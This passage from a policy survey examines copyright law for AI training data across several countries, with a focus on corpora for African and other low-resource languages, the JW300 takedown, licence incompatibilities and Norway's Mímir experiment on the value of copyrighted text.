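Companies that run a chatbot on their own servers can also filter out answers that match protected texts. A national institute that publishes its model's weights cannot enforce such a filter, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove it. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the weights would contain a copy of the text even if a filter blocked it from the answers.

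### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no special exception for text and data mining. Developers rely on fair use, for which judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Three trial judges applied this test to AI training in 2025, and they disagreed about the market effect.

In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. He found that this was not fair use because Ross was building a direct competitor. The tool did not generate text, so the case is less informative about language models.

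Judge William Alsup decided in June that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, because the company used them to build something very different from a book. He also allowed it to scan printed books it had bought. But he ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million. It later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

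Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but only because they had presented no meaningful evidence of market harm. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had compared this complaint to objecting when schools teach children to write well, but Chhabria rejected the comparison because no child can produce countless books with almost no effort.

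His argument might be stronger in a language where publishers bring out only a few dozen novels a year, because a single user could generate that many in a week. But authors in small languages have less to gain from suing in the United States. Only those who registered their works with the U.S. Copyright Office in time can claim the fixed damages that make such suits expensive for developers. The Anthropic settlement likewise covered only registered books. Few publishers of Basque or Icelandic novels have reason to register them in the United States, so most of their authors would have received nothing even if their books were in the pirated library.

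### Japan and Singapore

Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act lets anyone use a work for a purpose that does not involve enjoying what it expresses, such as data analysis. Lawmakers based the rule on the purpose of copyright, reasoning that readers pay for a work to enjoy its expression. The rule applies equally to companies and universities and has no opt-out. It does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the rights holder.

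The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright in Japan, explained in 2024 that under this limit a developer may not copy a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A site's robots.txt file can also matter if it blocks AI crawlers and suggests that the owner plans to sell such a database. A Japanese newspaper that wants to be paid for training data therefore has some protection, but only if it turns its archive into a product.

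Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes training a program to recognise patterns. Both companies and researchers may use this exception. They need lawful access to the text, so they cannot bypass a paywall, but a publisher cannot exclude the exception by contract. This makes Singapore's law more favourable to a commercial developer than Article 4, which lets the publisher opt out.

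### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

The African countries where much of the work on low-resource languages is done mostly have older rules, shared with Britain, that permit "fair dealing" with a work for listed purposes. None of the three acts in the lower half of the table has a specific exception for text and data mining.

| Country | Rule | Training for research | Commercial training |
|---|---|---|---|
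| United States | Fair use, decided case by case | Often fair | Depends on market harm and the source of the copies |
| Japan | Uses other than enjoyment of the work | Permitted | Permitted, unless it causes unreasonable harm |
| Singapore | Computational data analysis | Permitted with lawful access | Permitted with lawful access |
| Nigeria | Fair dealing, open list of purposes | Arguable | Uncertain |
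| Kenya | Fair dealing, closed list | Arguable | Probably needs permission |
| South Africa | Fair dealing, closed list | Arguable | Probably needs permission |

Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 is the most flexible of the three. Its list of permitted purposes begins with "such as", so a court could add others, and the factors judges must consider are close to the American ones. The list includes non-commercial research, so a university in Kano that collects Hausa news to train a research model would have a reasonable argument that its copying is allowed. A company selling a Hausa chatbot would have a weaker argument.

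Kenyan law allows copying for scientific research, private use, criticism and news reporting. Such rules usually protect quoting a passage or photocopying a chapter, which is very different from copying a whole archive and then releasing a model for general use. As a precaution, Mbogho and colleagues told their Kenyan contributors not to copy from copyrighted Bibles.

South Africa's 1978 copyright act permits fair dealing for research or private study. Parliament passed a bill to introduce American-style fair use, but in 2024 President Cyril Ramaphosa referred it to the Constitutional Court instead of signing it, because he had doubts about what it would take from authors and publishers.

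### Do strict rules hurt small languages most?

Several critics of strict copyright rules, including Biga (2026), argue that limits on text and data mining make it legally impossible or too risky to digitise and prepare local archives, so countries with such limits give up the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. Biga makes this argument in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels. Meta, which trains models on large amounts of text and would benefit from looser rules, funded the research. Biga supports the EU's opt-out as a compromise, provided that rights holders express it in a standard machine-readable form, but he believes that an exception without limits would add more to economic output.

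The argument depends partly on geography because copyright is territorial, and the law of the country where someone makes a copy normally governs the copying. A large company can choose where to train, while a national institute works in its own country with archives held there. IE-Forum's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright* reports that at the hearing in March 2026, Szpunar asked Google where it had trained its models, because the law of that place would apply.

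Getty's case against Stability AI in London shows how much the location of training can matter. Getty, which sells photographs, at first claimed that Stability had infringed its rights by training on them, but dropped this claim during the trial for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The court then found that the model itself was not an infringing copy, so neither claim succeeded, even though people in Britain could use the model.

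EU legislators tried to close this gap in the AI Act of 2024. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs. Recital 106, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, extends this duty to models trained elsewhere. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines the problem. Quintais told MLex that the recital causes more confusion than clarity, because training abroad is subject to local copyright law whatever happens to the model afterwards (*If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, 2025).

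Large companies therefore have more freedom, but a national institute in the EU is not necessarily worse off. Under Article 3, publishers cannot opt out of its research, whereas they can opt out of a company's training in the EU. It may also have lawful access to a national library's collection, which a foreign company could not obtain by crawling. The institute faces difficulties when it wants to turn research into a commercial service or share its corpus. A local start-up is in the worst position because it must respect every opt-out at home, cannot use the research exception and may lack the money to move its training abroad.

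The argument is stronger in Kenya or South Africa. Even a public university there has to rely on an old research exception with uncertain limits, while an American company can claim fair use when it trains on the same web pages in the United States. The university could also rent computers abroad, but someone would still have to scan the local archive in Nairobi or Cape Town, where local law applies to the copying.

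Permissive law has not been enough to produce good models for low-resource languages. Meta could rely on fair use when it trained Llama 3, yet the model did far worse in isiZulu than in English. The company had little commercial reason to look for more isiZulu text, and much of what exists was probably not online. A new exception in South African law would help a local team that wants to scan newspapers, but it would not make Meta look for them.

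#### Consent, pay and the market for news

Rights holders object that the critics consider only what developers lose. Under Article 4, authors who do nothing have in effect agreed to the copying, and those who object must learn how to say so in a form that crawlers recognise. The Parliamentary Assembly makes the same complaint and adds that the exceptions provide no payment. Publishers also fear that readers will ask a chatbot instead of visiting their sites. For a small language, this loss of readers could reduce the supply of new text.

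Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright?* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association, replies that voluntary licensing of valuable or restricted collections is growing because of the exception. The association rejects any general duty to ask for permission or pay a blanket fee. Some scholars with no commercial interest also worry about a duty to license. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, without settling questions of consent or how to share the money.

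A publisher's bargaining power depends on who wants its text. Szpunar believes that publishers are in a strong position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel disagrees. Google uses the same crawlers for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results and lose most of its readers. The problem is smaller for training alone, since blocking Google-Extended leaves a site in the search index. But a large developer has little reason to pay for 40 million words in a language with 400,000 speakers, because it would hardly notice their absence. A national institute needs those words and can expect the publisher to charge for them, unless the research exception applies.

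Governments could use public money to settle this conflict, as Norway has tried to do through an agreement with its rights holders. Another possibility is a fixed tariff, which Szpunar thinks may be preferable to individual licences where negotiation is expensive. Developers could then use every newspaper without asking permission, and the writers would still be paid. However, if the tariff were charged per word, English-language publishers would receive nearly all the money from large developers.

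## Why a training corpus often cannot be passed on

The EU's text and data mining exceptions let a team copy a newspaper archive for training but not share it with anyone else. In the United States, giving away complete works is much harder to defend as fair use than analysing them. *Building African Voices* (2022) describes a project that created synthetic voices for African languages. The team used recordings of the Bible in Suba, a language of Kenya, in its experiments but left them out of the public release because it could not redistribute them.

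Some countries allow limited sharing. German law lets researchers share the copies they made for text mining with a fixed group working on the same project, and with individuals who check the quality of the research. Access must end when the project or the check is finished. A German university could let a reviewer inspect the weekly newspaper's 40 million words, but it could not offer them for public download.

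Anyone who wants to share more needs permission from the rights holders, who can be hard to find. Most authors and organisations that publish in African languages have little or no online presence, according to *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021), an account of a programme to create datasets in these languages. Other rights holders refuse or never reply, as PIJIP, an intellectual property programme at American University in Washington, has noted.

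### The removal of JW300

African-language researchers lost their largest collection of text after the Bible because of one refusal. Agić and Vulić had downloaded this corpus from jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, and presented it in *JW300*. Most of it came from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, which appear in hundreds of languages. According to *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), the corpus held 1.3 million articles in 343 languages, with 109 million sentences and 1.48 billion tokens.

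The articles were translations of one another, so software could match their sentences. Each pair of languages had about 100,000 matched sentences on average, over three times as many as the Kenyan project collected per language in a year. For Afrikaans and Croatian, JW300 had 990,000. Without JW300, OPUS, a large public collection of translated texts, had 300,000 for that pair. *Natural language processing for African languages* reports that more than 100 of the languages were African.

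OPUS also hosted JW300, the corpus on which Masakhane built much of its early work. Hackett of EIFL, an organisation that supports libraries, writes that young developers across Africa could pick a language, download the sentences and train a translation model. As the project grew, Masakhane asked CIPIT, a centre for intellectual property law in Nairobi, whether this use of JW300 was legal. CIPIT found a copyright notice on jw.org that expressly ruled out text and data mining. It then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and they declined.

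The terms had never allowed anyone to republish the magazines. A year before JW300 came out, Watchtower told members in *Questions From Readers* that they could e-mail someone a copy of its publications or share a link, but could not post them on any other website, partly because opponents had used them to sow doubt among believers. Agić and Vulić nevertheless gave the licence on their 2019 poster as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", after a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. They did not own the text, so they could not license it.

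Published accounts disagree about the dates. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, and a later case study, *Masakhane*, both place the legal advice in 2023. Earlier documents suggest a different order:

- 2019: Agić and Vulić release JW300.
- March 2021: *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* calls it free for non-commercial use. In the same month AkashPB (2021), in *JW300 usage allowed?*, a post by a participant in a Yorùbá translation contest, mentions that a contest on news from Malawi does not allow it.
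- 2022: Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos (2022), in *Multilingual Open Text Release 1*, write that JW300 is unavailable because its distributors had no permission from the copyright holders.
- 23 January 2023: a conference in Pretoria has talks on the publisher's response to Masakhane and on Masakhane's legal rights, according to the programme, PIJIP's *A Right to Research in Africa?*.

CIPIT gave its advice before it asked for permission, and the refusal came before the conference. If the advice dated from 2023, all of this would have happened within about three weeks, so 2023 is more likely the year the case became widely known. JW300 was no longer publicly available by 2022, though it is unclear who asked for its removal.

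Accounts also differ on the consequences for Masakhane. Hackett reports that the translation models still exist and that only the dataset has fallen out of use. The *Masakhane* case study describes halted projects and models that nobody could deploy or share. Hackett's account is probably more reliable, because it was written soon after the conference and the case study says JW300 covers over 300 African languages, about three times the real number. Both report that the group stopped using the data, and the case study adds that the group turned to text collected by communities.

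A university in the EU or the United States might have been able to train on jw.org despite the notice, but Kenya has only a narrow copyright exception and Ghana has none that applies. Masakhane's members therefore faced different risks for the same work.

Text from jw.org still circulates in web corpora. Hutchinson cites an audit that found significant amounts of it, in 37 languages, in a preliminary version of Google's web corpus MADLAD-400. A rights holder can more easily notice a corpus that has its initials in the name than the same articles scattered through a web crawl.

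Later projects have been more careful. *JWSign* (2023), a corpus of Bible translations in sign languages, provides only links to videos on jw.org and a program that loads them. Its developers believed the site's terms allowed this, but still wrote to the organisation's legal offices in New York and Switzerland. They had received no reply when they published.

Palen-Michel and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting news from Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. Its staff are government employees, so their articles are in the public domain under American law. The team removed stories from the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, which are not in the public domain. That left 2.8 million articles in 44 languages. For 13 of those languages, the corpus had more text than Wikipedia, and for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, it had 50 times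 as much.

### Licences that do not fit together

Many developers of African corpora do own their text, or got it from someone who does, and release it under a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use a work on stated terms. The table gives the main terms of the current version, 4.0, and of CC0, under which the owner gives up all rights as far as the law allows. All the licences except CC0 require users to credit the source.

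| Licence | Sharing the text unchanged | Sharing an adapted version | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BY (Attribution) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BY-SA (ShareAlike) | Yes | Only under the same or a compatible licence | Yes |
| BY-NC (NonCommercial) | Non-commercially | Non-commercially | No |
| BY-NC-SA | Non-commercially | Non-commercially, under the same or a compatible licence | No |
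| BY-ND (NoDerivs) | Yes | No | Yes |
| BY-NC-ND | Non-commercially | No | No |

Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, checked the licences of more than twenty families of corpora used for African languages. He built a six-tier matrix to work out which can be combined, and applied it to Kituba (spoken in the Congo), Zarma (mainly Niger) and Mooré (mainly Burkina Faso). JW300 is his example of a corpus that nobody may distribute. He also documented a corpus of Congolese radio whose links are nearly all dead, and two corpora whose licence labels are wrong.

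One of the two is WAXAL, a collection of over 14,100 hours of speech in 27 African languages. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) states that the dataset is under CC BY 4.0, but van Gassen found that the dataset's page on the hosting site Hugging Face contradicts this. Google organised the project, but its African partners collected the recordings and kept full ownership of them. The contradiction may have arisen because Google can offer each part only on terms that its owner accepts.

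Such errors spread to later work. *WaxalNet* (2026) repeats the CC BY label and releases speech recognition models trained on WAXAL under the same licence, except those built on a Meta model with non-commercial terms. Whether a model must carry the licence of its training data is unsettled, but a company that relies on the label could still find that it has used recordings whose owners ruled out commercial use.

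The other mislabelled corpus comes from Tanzil, a project that publishes the text of the Quran. It has a CC BY label, which would let anyone adapt the text, but Tanzil's own notice permits only exact copies. The restriction makes sense for scripture, where a changed letter matters to believers, but it means that language researchers may not be allowed to do ordinary cleaning on a dataset listed as open.

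Missing information is also common. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026) scored 249 African language projects on criteria such as copyright status and licence clarity, and rated 144 of them a medium legal risk. The scores measure how well projects document their rights, so a medium rating does not mean anyone infringed copyright.

#### Does NoDerivs forbid tokenisation?

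Van Gassen claims in an online summary that a NoDerivs clause "silently prohibits tokenisation and annotation". If that were true, nobody could train a language model on such a text without further permission, because every model is trained on tokenised text.

The wording of version 4.0 does not support the claim. Users may produce adapted material as long as they do not share it, and technical changes needed for another format do not count as adapted material. A university can therefore tokenise a NoDerivs text, mark its parts of speech and train on the result. It cannot publish the annotated text if the annotation counts as an adaptation, but it may be able to publish the annotations separately, without the text. The version of van Gassen's summary in the proceedings edited by Matfunjwa and colleagues is closer to the licence, because it mentions only a ban on redistributing tokenised or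 annotated versions.

The broader claim is stronger for version 3.0, which gives no right to make adaptations, even private ones, beyond the technical changes. Many older corpora still use that version.

*CANDOR* (2026), which describes a corpus of dysarthric speech (speech affected by weak or poorly controlled muscles), shows how the current rule works in practice. The study's Portuguese model trained on 18,273 utterances, and all but 34 were synthetic speech modelled on recordings under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0. The developers kept the synthetic speech on their own machines and excluded it from the release, so they did not break the licence, but almost all of the model's training data is unavailable to anyone else. The developers admit that their own licence-tracking rules should have stopped them from creating the synthetic speech, and they have since added a check for NoDerivs terms.

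#### Merging two Yorùbá corpora

*The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) contains 24,905 Yorùbá sentences under CC BY-NC 4.0. The Yorùbá Wikipedia is under CC BY-SA 4.0. Suppose a university wants to use both.

A research group can train a model on Wikipedia text together with sentences licensed only for non-commercial use, because its own use is not commercial and neither licence obliges it to publish anything. It can normally also release the two side by side, in separate folders with separate licences. A company could then use only the Wikipedia folder.

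The conflict arises if the university edits the material into a single new text, for instance by combining sentences from both corpora into short stories. The ShareAlike licence requires it to release the stories on terms that allow commercial use, but the NonCommercial licence forbids commercial use. The university would therefore have to drop one source or ask its rights holders for different terms.

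ShareAlike and NonCommercial texts can go into one published dataset if they stay separate and unchanged, so Van Gassen's rule that they cannot is too broad. *Carolina* (2023), a corpus of Brazilian Portuguese, contains texts that came with 32 licences. Its developers placed nearly all of the texts under one of two licences, about two-thirds under CC BY-NC-SA and one-third under CC BY-SA, and recorded each document's old and new licence.

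Developers can separate restricted text from the rest of a corpus only if they keep track of sources from the start. About 11,000 sentences in the ÌròyìnSpeech corpus came from two older collections with non-commercial terms, and editors then split and shortened them and changed names. When the team later tried to match these sentences to the originals, it found 65 exact copies and 921 with substantial overlap, together less than a tenth of the 11,000. It could no longer separate the restricted sentences from the rest, so it put the whole corpus under the strictest terms. Some of the sentences are also available under CC0 from Mozilla's Common Voice project, and the team supplies a record for finding them.

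### What the licence on a web corpus covers

Web corpora usually carry permissive licences. FineWeb2 is under ODC-By, which requires users only to credit the database, and MultiSynt/MT is under CC0. Neither project's developers own the web pages, so these licences can cover only what the developers added.

The journalist or publisher owns the copyright in a newspaper article in such a corpus. The developers may have rights in the selection and arrangement of the collection, and EU law gives them a separate database right if they invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. ODC-By licenses the developers' rights but expressly excludes rights in the individual contents. If the developers apply CC0 to the corpus instead, the article's copyright also remains in place.

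*gaBERT* (2021), which presents a language model for Irish, notes that ParaCrawl does not own the texts in its web corpus and has put only the packaging under CC0. Others often leave out this distinction when they list their sources. OPUS's *HPLT* download page gives "CC0" as the licence for HPLT's translated web text, and *A Partition Cover Approach to Tokenization* (2025) lists only an ODC-By licence for RefinedWeb, an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

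A developer who receives a merged corpus may wrongly assume that its licence covers all the text in it. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) merges the Somali Wikipedia, Somali text from HPLT 2.0 and an older web corpus into 303 million tokens. Its developers treated HPLT as CC0 and released everything under CC BY-SA, as Wikipedia requires. This would be correct if the three sources were fully licensed. But a Somali news site that never agreed to any licence still owns its articles, and a ShareAlike label on the corpus does not give users permission to copy them.

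### Who bears the risk

Hosts generally deal with this uncertainty by promising to remove files. On the page for its Bible corpus, OPUS says that it owns none of the texts, offers only files it believes it is free to redistribute, and will take them down if anyone doubts that they are legal. *Targum* (2026), a corpus of New Testament translations, also promises to remove any translation if its copyright holder asks, but it takes more precautions. It publishes only translations that are in the public domain or openly licensed, and shares copyrighted ones with researchers on request for non-commercial use. But sending a researcher a copy is still redistribution, so it also needs a legal basis.

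Removing a corpus does not resolve the legal position of people who have already downloaded it. Someone who used JW300 in 2020 had made their own copies and could not rely on a licence from people who did not own the text. Creative Commons licences do not guarantee that the licensor holds the rights. A developer who copied in good faith may face lower damages in some countries, but is usually still liable.

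BookCorpus, an English collection of self-published novels that many early language models trained on, is no longer available from its original download page, which now directs visitors to collect their own copies from Smashwords, the site where the novels first appeared. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) found a sentence forbidding redistribution of the book, even for non-commercial purposes, 111 times in the corpus, and a notice with a similar ban 109 times. Some of the books were no longer free, so a team rebuilding the corpus would have to pay for them.

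A small university is more exposed to these risks than a large company because it may have no lawyer to check the sources and no other text in the language if a corpus disappears. Researchers working on English could replace BookCorpus with other collections of books, but Masakhane's Kathleen Siminyu told Hackett that losing JW300 had left "a gap in the community".

### Terms for library collections

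For many languages, national libraries hold the best replacement, but legal deposit gives them copies of publications, not the copyright. They can generally publish the full text of works whose copyright has expired, but for works still in copyright they need an agreement with the rights holders, as in Norway, or a law that permits the particular use. Such a law can be narrow. In Britain, readers can use electronic works received through legal deposit only on library premises, and each library may show a given work to only one reader at a time.

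Libraries can also keep the files on their own computers and let researchers train models or analyse the texts there, so that only the results leave the library. A library in the EU could rely on the research exception to make the copies. This arrangement would let researchers use newspapers and novels that the library could never publish, but every other team would have to apply for the same access, and a memorised passage in the finished model could still raise copyright questions.

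Europe has no common policy yet. In *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026), CENL, the association of European national librarians, asked each national library to describe, by 15 August 2026, its text datasets and their use in AI. The survey covers controlled access as well as downloads, and its results will inform a white paper on how libraries create, govern and share such data.

Old texts are easier to release. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, about as many words as the whole Basque part of HPLT 3.0 has tokens. Its developers reviewed the rights for each source and published the full text of 294,369 documents. Documents from the Internet Archive carry a public domain mark only if the library that holds the original states that it is out of copyright. 93% of them meet this condition, and the developers flag the rest individually. They also released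 a complete list of document identifiers under CC0, which they could do because identifiers are facts.

*Open Korean Historical Corpus* (2025) includes the full text of documents from before 1963, which make up 41.9% of its documents and contain 2.1 billion tokens. For later copyrighted works, it gives only titles, descriptions and links to the original sites. The whole corpus has a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, but this does not restore the expired copyright in a newspaper from 1920, so someone who obtains the same page from another source can use it commercially.

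Using only public-domain text leaves small languages with an old-fashioned corpus at best. A model trained on Polish from before 1918 learns spellings that schools no longer teach and doesn't learn the word for a computer. Many languages also have little printed matter that old. Almost all of a weekly newspaper's seventy-year archive would be excluded because it is still in copyright.

### Licences that protect the community

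Some communities could share their text freely but choose not to. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, regards itself as the guardian of the language data people have given it, and grants access only for uses that benefit Māori. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship.

African lawyers and researchers have developed a more general model, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* (Koros and Ogonjo, 2025) points out that standard open licences treat all users of a dataset alike. The new licence divides users into tiers. According to CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, the organisation in charge of a dataset keeps some control over how others use it and can set conditions for commercial users. The licence is already used for the Mozilla Data Collective's *Kituba-TTS-Dataset*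 (2025), which contains nearly six hours of recordings of one speaker reading aloud, along with the text.

Supporters argue that giving everyone the same terms is unfair when some users have more resources than others. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company may both download the same free dataset, but only the company has the computers to build a product from it. Open Future's *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (2026) calls the result "not democratization but value extraction". Speakers who supplied the text may then have to pay for a service built on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) says that open data often lets AI developers sidestep questions of privacy and copyright, and wants developers to give more attention to the communities the data comes from.

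The strongest practical objection is that a licence controls only acts that need permission. If a Kituba text is freely readable online, a company in Singapore may be able to copy it for training regardless of the licence, and one in the United States may claim fair use. The licence's conditions then bind mainly the universities and small firms that read licences carefully. A community can prevent this by keeping the text behind a login, but that also keeps out crawlers that would have added it to open corpora.

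Special terms also make texts harder to combine. A corpus with different terms for commercial users cannot be combined with Wikipedia text in an adapted work, because ShareAlike does not allow extra conditions. Each such licence adds to the incompatibilities that van Gassen describes. For a language with very little text, keeping the corpora apart may leave speakers with a worse model, and the company the terms were aimed at may never have been interested in the text.

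Stewardship also depends on knowing who can represent a language's speakers. Te Hiku Media works among the people whose voices it records, but a language with several million speakers in three countries may have no organisation that most of them would accept. A steward could also refuse a use that many speakers want, such as a commercial keyboard or a medical translator.

The case for restricting a few hours of recordings or a small set of sentences is fairly strong, because the data would add almost nothing to a pre-training corpus, but a company might pay for it to build a synthetic voice or test a product. Restrictive terms do more harm for large text collections, where pooling matters more. But Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so a community that releases its corpus under CC BY cannot withdraw permission from companies that already have the text. If it restricts access at first,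 it can still open the corpus later.

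## What copyrighted text adds to a model, and what it costs to license

A licence is worth its price only if the text improves a model enough. Norway's government commissioned an experiment to measure the improvement, then paid for newspaper text to train a national model.

In November 2023, organisations of Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation for the use of their works in generative AI. The Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library on 8 December to investigate what copyrighted text adds to a model and to consider a compensation scheme, according to NorwAI's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content* (2024). NorwAI, a research centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, joined the library and the University of Oslo in the project. They had until July 2024 to collect the text, train the models and test them.

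### The Mímir experiment

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the two corpora the project built. The base corpus has 40.1 billion words. The extended corpus has 82.1 billion and adds 18.1 billion words from books and 9.1 billion from newspapers, all under publishers' control. The library had already scanned almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. Broadcasters and newspaper groups supplied paywalled articles and cleaner copies.

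The base corpus contains some copyrighted text. About 28 billion of its words come from web crawls, and it includes some newspapers that publishers had released for language technology. The experiment therefore measures only what publishers' books and newspapers add to ordinary web text, not the value of all copyrighted text.

The researchers trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each. They report using 270,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor or similar chip) in total, although the runs they list add up to about 234,000. They trained two models from scratch, one on each corpus. Two others had a warm start, meaning they continued training from the weights of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on English. All four trained on about 268 billion tokens.

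The team made nine more models by training the finished base model for another 10,000 steps, each time on a different selection of protected text, such as fiction or newspapers. The last four models were versions of the first four, trained further to follow instructions.

The team tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped them into nine skills and added up the nine scores, for a maximum of 900. The table ranks the models trained from scratch, before any instruction training.

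| Training text | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Extended corpus | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Base, then non-fiction and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Base, then books written in Norwegian and newspapers | 436.8 | +5.5% |
| Base, then all books and newspapers | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Base, then books written in Norwegian | 427.9 | +3.4% |
| Base, then non-fiction | 427.4 | +3.2% |
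| Base, then all books | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Base corpus | 414.0 | – |
| Base, then translated books | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% |

De la Rosa and colleagues write that only fiction lowered the total score, but in their detailed scores the model trained on translated books also falls below the base model.

Of the nine models, the fiction model wrote the most varied text and had the worst grammar and punctuation. The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate, whose novels use very few full stops. The report acknowledges that Norwegian has no good tests of creative writing, which may tilt the results towards tasks that are commercially valuable and easy to automate. The results are therefore a poor basis for deciding that novelists deserve less payment than journalists.

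### How much of the gain came from publishers' text

The extended corpus has 42 billion more words than the base corpus, but only 27 billion of them come from publishers' books and newspapers. The other 15 billion are web pages, computer code, Wikipedia articles and old English books, which the team added to keep the balance between languages the same. The Wikipedia portion grew from 1 billion words to 2.8 billion. The extended model was also trained for about two passes over its text instead of three, though at so few passes this probably made little difference.

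The scores for each skill give some idea of what publishers' text contributed.

| Skill | Base | Extended | Base, then newspapers | Base, then fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 69.5 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
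| Norwegian grammar and usage | 38.3 | 47.6 | 58.2 | 41.2 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 41.0 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 | 52.9 | 37.3 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 64.3 |

More than nine-tenths of the extended model's gain comes from grammar and usage, summarising and sentiment. All nine models that trained further on publishers' text summarised worse than the base model, which suggests that such text did not cause the extended model's better summaries. None of the nine gained more than a point in world knowledge. The extended model may have improved in those three skills because of its additional Wikipedia and web text, or because protected text helps more when a model trains on it from the start.

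The nine models also had 16% more training than the base model they were compared with. During the extra steps, the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, fell to a tenth of its starting value. Lowering the rate often improves a model whatever the training data. A proper control would be the base model trained for 10,000 more steps on its own corpus, but none of the 17 models was trained this way.

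The fiction model is a partial control because it had the same extra training. It still scored below the base model, so extra steps alone are unlikely to explain a 6% gain. But even fiction and translated books improved sentiment and grammar, so some of the newspaper model's advantage in these skills probably comes from longer training.

Comparing the nine models with each other is safer, and the newspaper model scored 32 points higher than the fiction model. Even this comparison is uneven, because the team repeated the smaller collections to fill the same number of training steps. According to the National Library, the fiction model went through the fiction more than five times, while the newspaper model went through the newspapers only about twice.

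The newspaper model gained 11 points in translation, which is odd because none of the three models trained on newspapers together with books gained anything in that skill. Excluding translation lowers the newspaper model's overall gain from 6.4% to 4.0% and raises the gain from non-fiction and newspapers to 7.5%. Differences of a point or two between the models in the ranking therefore mean little.

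The total is a crude measure. It adds accuracy on multiple-choice questions to word overlap with a reference translation and to statistics such as sentence length, although a point doesn't mean the same thing in each. For every task, the team tried four to six prompts with up to 16 worked examples and kept the best result, so a model that does well with only one prompt can score as high as one that does well with all of them. The team also trained each model only once, so the variation in totals between identical runs is unknown.

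### Starting from an existing model

Mistral 7B, without any further training in Norwegian, scored 448.0, higher than the model trained from scratch on the extended corpus, which includes Norwegian books and newspapers. Mistral was much worse at Norwegian grammar and at summarising, but made up for it with higher scores on sentiment, reading comprehension and world knowledge.

The warm-started models did better still, but publishers' text made almost no difference to them. Their total score was 480.3 with the base corpus and 483.0 with the extended corpus, a gain of 0.6%. The model without publishers' text was better at sentiment, world knowledge and Norwegian usage. After instruction training, the gap shrank to half a point. Starting from Mistral's weights added 66 points to the base model, more than twice what publishers' text added to a model trained from scratch.

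De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral may have already trained on so much text that more of it brought little improvement, or it may have already trained on similar books and newspapers. Mistral's developer has not disclosed the training data, so nobody can tell which is right. If the data included copyrighted books, both warm-started models benefited from protected text, and the small gap between them is a poor measure of its value. The researchers regret that they did not also use a model with published training data, such as OLMo.

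This result matters more in practice than the 6.7%, because a warm start is cheaper and produced a better model. Summaries for policymakers tend to leave it out. For example, *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* (2025), a page from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), reports only that models trained on protected Norwegian material are better.

#### Swedish news

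A Swedish experiment suggests that copyrighted text can help an existing model considerably, at least with local knowledge. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued training Ministral 3, a newer model family from Mistral's developer, on 14.6 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, where Borggren works. The articles date from 1991 to 2026 and total 8.5 billion tokens. The researchers tested the results on six newsroom tasks, such as writing headlines and answering quiz questions.

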